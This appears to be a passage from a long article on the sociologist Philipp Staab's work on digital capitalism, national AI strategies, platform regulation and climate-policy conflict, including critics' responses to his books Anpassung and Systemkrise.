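Pfeiffer calls Staab's analysis of proprietary markets empirically correct and intellectually stimulating, but says it doesn't explain how labour creates value in an economy that such markets dominate. The Marxist philosopher Wolfgang Fritz Haug had discussed the book in 2020 in the journal *Das Argument*. According to Staab, both Pfeiffer and Haug found it not Marxist enough, while Kraemer and Gasser found too much political economy in it. He replied that he chooses theories that bring out what matters in a case and feels no duty to be loyal to Marx.

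This is a good answer to anyone who demands loyalty, but Pfeiffer's objection was about substance. A market owner lives on a share of other people's sales, so if every company tried to do the same, there would be no sales left to share. Staab therefore needs a theory, Marxist or not, of where producers' income comes from, at least if he wants to imagine his model spreading through the whole economy.

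Kraemer and Gasser themselves object that Staab leaves sociology only the task of studying consequences. He explains why states and investors wanted the commercial internet, but hardly why so many people enjoy using it. They point to online communities and fans, who give products much of their appeal without being paid.

Staab largely accepts this. He regards founders' and managers' talk of solving humanity's problems as advertising, because in conversation they soon turn to investors and competitors. That is a reason to distrust managers, but Kraemer and Gasser had asked about users. He also agrees with Schimank that the book lacks a theory of public debate on digital platforms, and he has since written on the subject with the political scientist Thorsten Thiel. He responds to the remaining criticisms by saying that books have to be finished at some point.

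### The prize and the English edition

In 2021 Staab received the Hans Matthöfer Prize, a German award for writing on economics. According to Suhrkamp, the jury concluded from his analysis that economic policy for the internet needed a fundamental rethink.

The English translation took longer. In spring 2020 the pandemic led publishers to cut their programmes, and Staab had children at home to look after and teach. Manchester University Press published the book in March 2024 as *Markets and power in digital capitalism*. It keeps the seven-chapter structure, and Staab had announced updated empirical data. Those who recommended it include Nick Srnicek, whose theory of platform capitalism Staab criticises in the book, and Cecilia Rikap, whose work on intellectual monopolies Cooiman had cited against him.

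Coyle found the book more nuanced than most attacks on big technology companies, because Staab takes the benefits to users seriously. These companies reminded her as much of company towns, where an employer provided housing and shops, as of the East India Company. Staab remarks that start-ups can often grow only by selling themselves to a large company. Amazon had just given up its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, because it expected European and American authorities to forbid it. Coyle concluded that if regulators continued to block such deals, investors would lose one of their main ways of getting their money back.

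## Professor in Berlin: technology policy, AI and ecological conflict (2019–2026)

In February 2019, months before *Digitaler Kapitalismus* came out, Staab became professor of the Sociology of the Future of Work at Humboldt University and the Einstein Center Digital Future. Berlin's universities had set up the centre two years earlier so that computer scientists and engineers would work alongside people who study the effects of technology. Staab has sat on its board since 2023. In 2024 his title changed to professor of the Sociology of Work, Economy and Technological Change. The broader title better fits his Berlin research, much of which is about governments and climate policy.

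Humboldt University of Berlin's team page lists eight researchers at his chair. They include Christoph Sorg, Franziska Cooiman, and his main co-authors on technology policy, Dominik Piétron and Sandra Sieron.

On his appointment, Staab told the Einstein Center Digital Future that digital capitalism was entering its "second half". He planned to compare industrial platforms to find out whether a few companies would become as powerful in industry as they already were on the internet. His other subject was the political economy of artificial intelligence. He said digital capitalism had begun with an entrepreneurial state, one that funds and buys new technology and organises markets for it instead of only regulating it. He thought another such state was now forming in Germany and Europe around AI.

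### Three governments and their plans for AI

Staab and Piétron took up this idea in an article for Frey and Schaupp's special issue *The Politics of Techno-Futures* (2020). Almost all industrial countries had adopted a national AI strategy within about three years. Staab and Piétron used "AI" mainly to mean machine learning, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. They argued that governments took an interest in AI because Google, Amazon and a few others controlled much of its infrastructure. These companies were also starting to sell business software to older firms, which did not want to depend on them.

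The article compares the United States, China and Germany, which political economists usually assign to different types of capitalism. Staab and Piétron asked whether the three governments were becoming more alike or continuing their own traditions. They coded 18 government documents according to how each state pays for research, steers it towards political goals and regulates markets. They compared the results with other scholars' accounts of each country's earlier industrial policy.

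The American government had funded AI research since the 1960s, despite the country's free-market reputation, and spent $1.1 billion on it in 2015. Its model agency is DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where small offices choose projects, finance companies directly and stop paying if the work fails. Protection against foreign competitors was new. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration tightened the rules on foreign investment in American technology companies.

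In China, the party leadership sets broad goals and provincial officials compete to meet them, often together with private investors. Some local administrations raised AI funds worth billions of dollars. The science ministry also picked four companies, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, and divided fields such as self-driving cars and speech recognition among them, which is closer to central planning.

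The change was greatest in Germany, where governments had mostly confined themselves to basic research and regional support. In its strategy of December 2018, the government promised an extra three billion euros by 2025 and a hundred new professorships. It also set up an agency modelled on DARPA and planned Gaia-X, a cloud service on which European companies could share data without using American servers. It even wanted to be able to buy shares in important companies to prevent foreign takeovers.

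Staab and Piétron concluded that all three countries were moving towards the same model, in which many offices with their own budgets compete to reach goals set by politicians. AI also gave governments a reason to intervene. Nobody could yet point to measured productivity gains from it, so officials cited other countries' ambitions, and each new strategy gave the next government another argument for intervening. The two researchers also saw an opportunity for citizens, who may be able to demand more say in how governments shape the economy once governments do so openly.

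The evidence is good on how governments justified their policies but weaker on what they did, because strategy papers state intentions. Staab and Piétron also found that the United States and Germany were making investment harder for foreigners, while China was giving foreign investors tax breaks. They use the word "renaissance" in their subtitle to describe the return of the interventionist state, although by their own account American intervention had never really stopped.

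### Regulating platforms

The European Union has very few leading digital companies and depends on American platforms. In *Counter-Hegemonic Neoliberalism*, Staab, Sieron and Piétron interpret its attempts to regulate them. As the title implies, they see a policy that is directed against the dominant companies but is still neoliberal. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, for example, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above those of other sellers. This limits the platforms' control over access to the markets they own, but leaves those markets in private hands.

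With Thorsten Thiel, Staab turned to public debate on such platforms. They started from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's 1962 argument that commercial mass media were turning citizens into passive consumers. Social media are also commercial, but they depend on users constantly expressing themselves in public. Staab and Thiel call this "privatisation without privatism".

Staab also began to connect digital technology with ecology. *Sustainable Digital Market Design* (Piétron, Staab and Hofmann 2022), a policy study for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, proposed using data to build a circular economy, in which materials stay in use as long as possible. Staab's own next book was much less hopeful about solving ecological problems.

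### Adaptation instead of progress

Suhrkamp published Staab's *Anpassung. Leitmotiv der nächsten Gesellschaft* ("Adaptation: Leitmotif of the Coming Society") in October 2022. In his early research, he had met cleaners and postal workers who could not picture a better future. He now suspected that whole societies were losing the prospect of one.

As Staab (2022) explains in *Adaptation*, an English version of the introduction, sociologists usually judge modern societies by how much freedom they give people to shape their own lives. But most people can pursue self-realisation only once they have food, shelter and some security. Economic growth provided these in the rich countries, but it also damaged the climate and the natural world so much that survival is in question again. The sociologist Ulrich Beck described such side effects in 1986 and hoped that critical citizens and consumers would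 control them, a hope Staab considers disappointed. Even the climate change that politicians call manageable, with warming of 1.5 to 2 degrees above pre-industrial levels, means more of the disasters that about one degree has already caused.

He therefore expects self-preservation, meaning securing one's life or society against threats, to replace self-realisation and progress as the guiding aim. Staab argues that adaptation is a condition of freedom, because people who are not safe cannot realise themselves, whereas critical sociologists tend to treat adaptation and freedom as opposites. He even finds some relief in giving up on progress, since people no longer have to make a show of their individuality or pretend that a little more effort would solve the planet's problems.

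Staab's main example is the pandemic, when governments declared some jobs essential and the work of keeping others alive counted for more than better-paid careers. He treats essential workers as an avant-garde, as he had once treated the internet companies, and draws on 79 interviews with people in health care, education, security and infrastructure. The interviewees were badly overworked and had withdrawn to their families and closest friends. They wanted a more equal society, the same rules for everyone, competent leaders with clear responsibilities, and time when nobody asked anything of them.

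Staab interprets these wishes as a "technocratic yearning", a longing for experts to deal with threats to survival without political quarrels. He also sees it in the climate movement, and he expects a "protective technocracy" to be the kind of government that suits an adaptive society.

The political scientist Claus Leggewie praised *Adaptation* for its grounding in sociology and its closeness to the evidence, in a line that appears on Suhrkamp's page for the book. But he titled his 2022 review *Technocracy revisited?*, which is a fair question because government by experts is an old idea with many critics.

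The sociologist Niklas Haarbusch (2024) argued against it in detail in *WSI-Mitteilungen*. He thinks Staab makes the climate movement look technocratic by reducing it to the slogan "Listen to the science" and leaving out its demands for justice between generations and between rich and poor countries. Haarbusch is not surprised by the interviews, since people under stress tend to concentrate on what is close to them. He doubts that an exhausted intensive-care nurse in a pandemic can tell us much about the normal citizen of the future. He also recalls that political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s already believed that citizens who care only about results help keep a democracy stable.

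Staab says he wants to examine adaptation without praising or condemning it. The wishes he reports are believable, but he concludes more from them than they support. A nurse who wants clear leadership at work has not said how she would like the country to be run. Experts also cannot simply bring about a more equal society, because some people would have to give something up and would object.

### A house on fire

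Since the early 1990s, between 80 and 90% of Germans have said in surveys that environmental problems worry them. Yet when the government of 2021 to 2025 tried to move the economy towards climate neutrality, a law on replacing heating systems caused a national outcry and farmers blocked motorways. The government then lost an early election badly. In *Systemkrise* ("System Crisis"), Staab (2025) compares the country to a burning house where most of the residents are afraid of the flames but chase the fire brigade away.

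In late August 2025, in Speckmann's interview *Es wird nicht mehr an eine bessere Zukunft geglaubt*, Staab rejected the common explanation that climate policy costs poorer people too much and that more generous help would have won them over. He pointed to the Lausitz, a coal region in eastern Germany. The government cushioned the miners' exit from their jobs and billions of euros went to the region, but 40% of voters there still chose the far-right AfD. Speckmann objected that the government had added social support to the heating law only later. Staab replied that people with some basic trust in politics would have waited for the improvements.

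He is probably right that money alone would not have been enough. But his reply makes trust the decisive factor, and people can lose trust in a government for reasons unrelated to fear for their way of life. The Lausitz is hard to use as evidence for the same reason, since people there may vote for the AfD as much because of immigration as because of coal.

### Habermas in reverse

The subtitle of *Systemkrise*, "Legitimation Problems in Green Capitalism", alludes to a 1973 book by Habermas. Habermas distinguishes between system and lifeworld. The system is the economy and the state administration, which work through money and power. The lifeworld is everyday life among families, friends and neighbours, where people form their ideas of what is good and right by talking to one another.

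Habermas expected a crisis because people would want more than the system gave them. The post-war state kept workers content with welfare benefits, but benefits could not replace a say in how society was run. New protest movements might eventually refuse to accept benefits without that say.

According to Staab, this crisis never came, because the system responded by offering people more freedom to realise themselves. Over time, this freedom weakened the ties of family, community and workplace on which people relied, and many became fully occupied with defending what they had. Green modernisation was supposed to leave their way of life untouched, but it extended to the boilers in their homes. They took this as an attack, encouraged by politicians on the right such as the Christian Democrat Mario Voigt, who spoke of an "energy Stasi".

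Habermas expected the lifeworld to rebel in the name of emancipation. Staab describes the opposite crisis, in which the system has to change and people rebel to keep things as they are. He calls this the "secession of the lifeworld".

### Interviews with the fire brigade

Staab and his students also interviewed 72 people working in the main industries of green modernisation. They had expected enthusiastic supporters but found few. Staab sorted the interviewees into three groups by outlook.

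People in what Staab calls the lifeworld of defence, which includes many workers in green trades, had more or less accepted that nobody could stop the ecological crisis. Car workers were willing to go along with the changes as long as their own lives stayed stable. In the lifeworld of green capital, start-up founders and their staff saw the transition mainly as a commercial opportunity. Some of those with substantial resources wanted a state run by experts that would protect their business interests, against the population if necessary. When the policy came under attack, it found notable support only in the lifeworld of engagement, among university graduates and people who saw the effects of climate change or species loss in their own jobs.

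In *Theoriesalto mit Habermas*, Christoph Deutschmann (2025), a retired professor of sociology at Tübingen, finds many of these observations revealing but does not think they support the theory. If self-preservation means a culture of aggressively defending the existing way of life, he argues, it exists in some groups but does not describe how society as a whole has reacted to the ecological crisis. If it means that people muddle through as best they can, the claim is hard to dispute, but it is true of almost everybody and explains nothing.

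He also cannot find the common pattern in the interviews, where the lifeworld of defence includes resignation about the climate, complaints about the government and tradespeople's pride in their craft. He would have turned to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a set of separate systems, such as business, politics and science, each with its own way of handling problems. In this reading, the interviewees are trying to translate ecology into the terms of their own field, or are frustrated that the fields don't work together.

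Deutschmann also objects that a "lifeworld of capital" makes no sense in Habermas's terms, because capital belongs to the system. This is his weakest objection, because investors have everyday ideas of right and wrong like everybody else, and Deutschmann himself notes that Habermas had difficulty deciding where companies belong.

The ambiguity is a more serious problem. Staab spoke to Speckmann before the review appeared, so the interview is not a reply to it, but it illustrates Deutschmann's point. Staab said that the opponents of green policy and the founders of green start-ups both act under fundamental fears for their self-preservation. The opponents protest in the streets, while the founders blame politicians for holding them back, because this lets them believe they could otherwise solve the problem. If the same fear explains both, it is hard to think of behaviour it would not explain.

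The two books show a similar tension. In *Anpassung*, threats make people long for competent experts, while in *Systemkrise* they make people chase the experts away. Both may be true. The pandemic was an immediate danger, whereas daily life mostly continues as normal despite climate change, and Staab told Speckmann that this normality helps people keep the danger out of their minds. Perhaps people accept rules once a threat has arrived but defend their habits while it is still approaching. This distinction would make the idea of self-preservation more precise and testable.

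Peter Flick (2025), a teacher who reviewed the book for the website socialnet, considers the chapter on the interviews its most worthwhile part. He is not convinced by the political conclusion, in which Staab asks whether entrepreneurs who go into politics could give climate policy new energy. In the interview, Staab himself named the British green-energy entrepreneur Dale Vince as an example but thought such people unlikely to succeed at present. He advised the climate movement to wait for unexpected opportunities and use them, with less "listen to science" and more "game the system". This advice differs greatly from the protective technocracy of three years earlier.

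### Back to service work

Staab has continued to study who benefits from digital capitalism. In *Digitalisation Elites in Germany*, a talk at the Berlin conference re:publica, Staab and Hubrich (2025) asked what Germany can expect from a digital economy that mainly serves the American technology elite. Lion Hubrich is writing his doctorate on these elites at Humboldt University. Staab's interests also include critical infrastructures, according to Expertise-Landkarte's profile *Prof. Philipp Staab*.

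His recent remarks on technology are more sceptical than his 2019 plans. In the August 2025 interview, he described hope for future inventions to combat climate change as a substitute for the ability to act now. He spoke of technology in general and did not mention AI.

Staab had made a related point about digitalisation on 5 November 2024 in *Dienstleistungsarbeit Quo Vadis* ("Where Is Service Work Heading?"), a lecture to the service union Verdi that returned to the subject of his doctorate. He said the planned "great transformation" to a green and digital economy had been about industry and had hardly considered services. He now expected a "great absorption" instead, in which governments would be busy coping with successive shocks and would promise security where they had once promised progress. Digitalisation would then appeal to conservatives as a way to provide more security with little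 money.

Someone has to absorb shocks, whether in disaster relief, psychological care or the everyday jobs that proved essential in the pandemic. Staab therefore expected more pressure on service workers but also more political room for their demands. He advised the union to fight for advisory boards on new technology with half the seats held by employees, for trial periods, and for the protection of work done in direct contact with people. He called this "judo politics" because the union would use the force of the coming changes for its own ends.

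The pandemic is not an encouraging precedent. Staab told Speckmann the following summer that people had applauded nurses from their balconies, and that the left had missed the chance to expand the welfare state.
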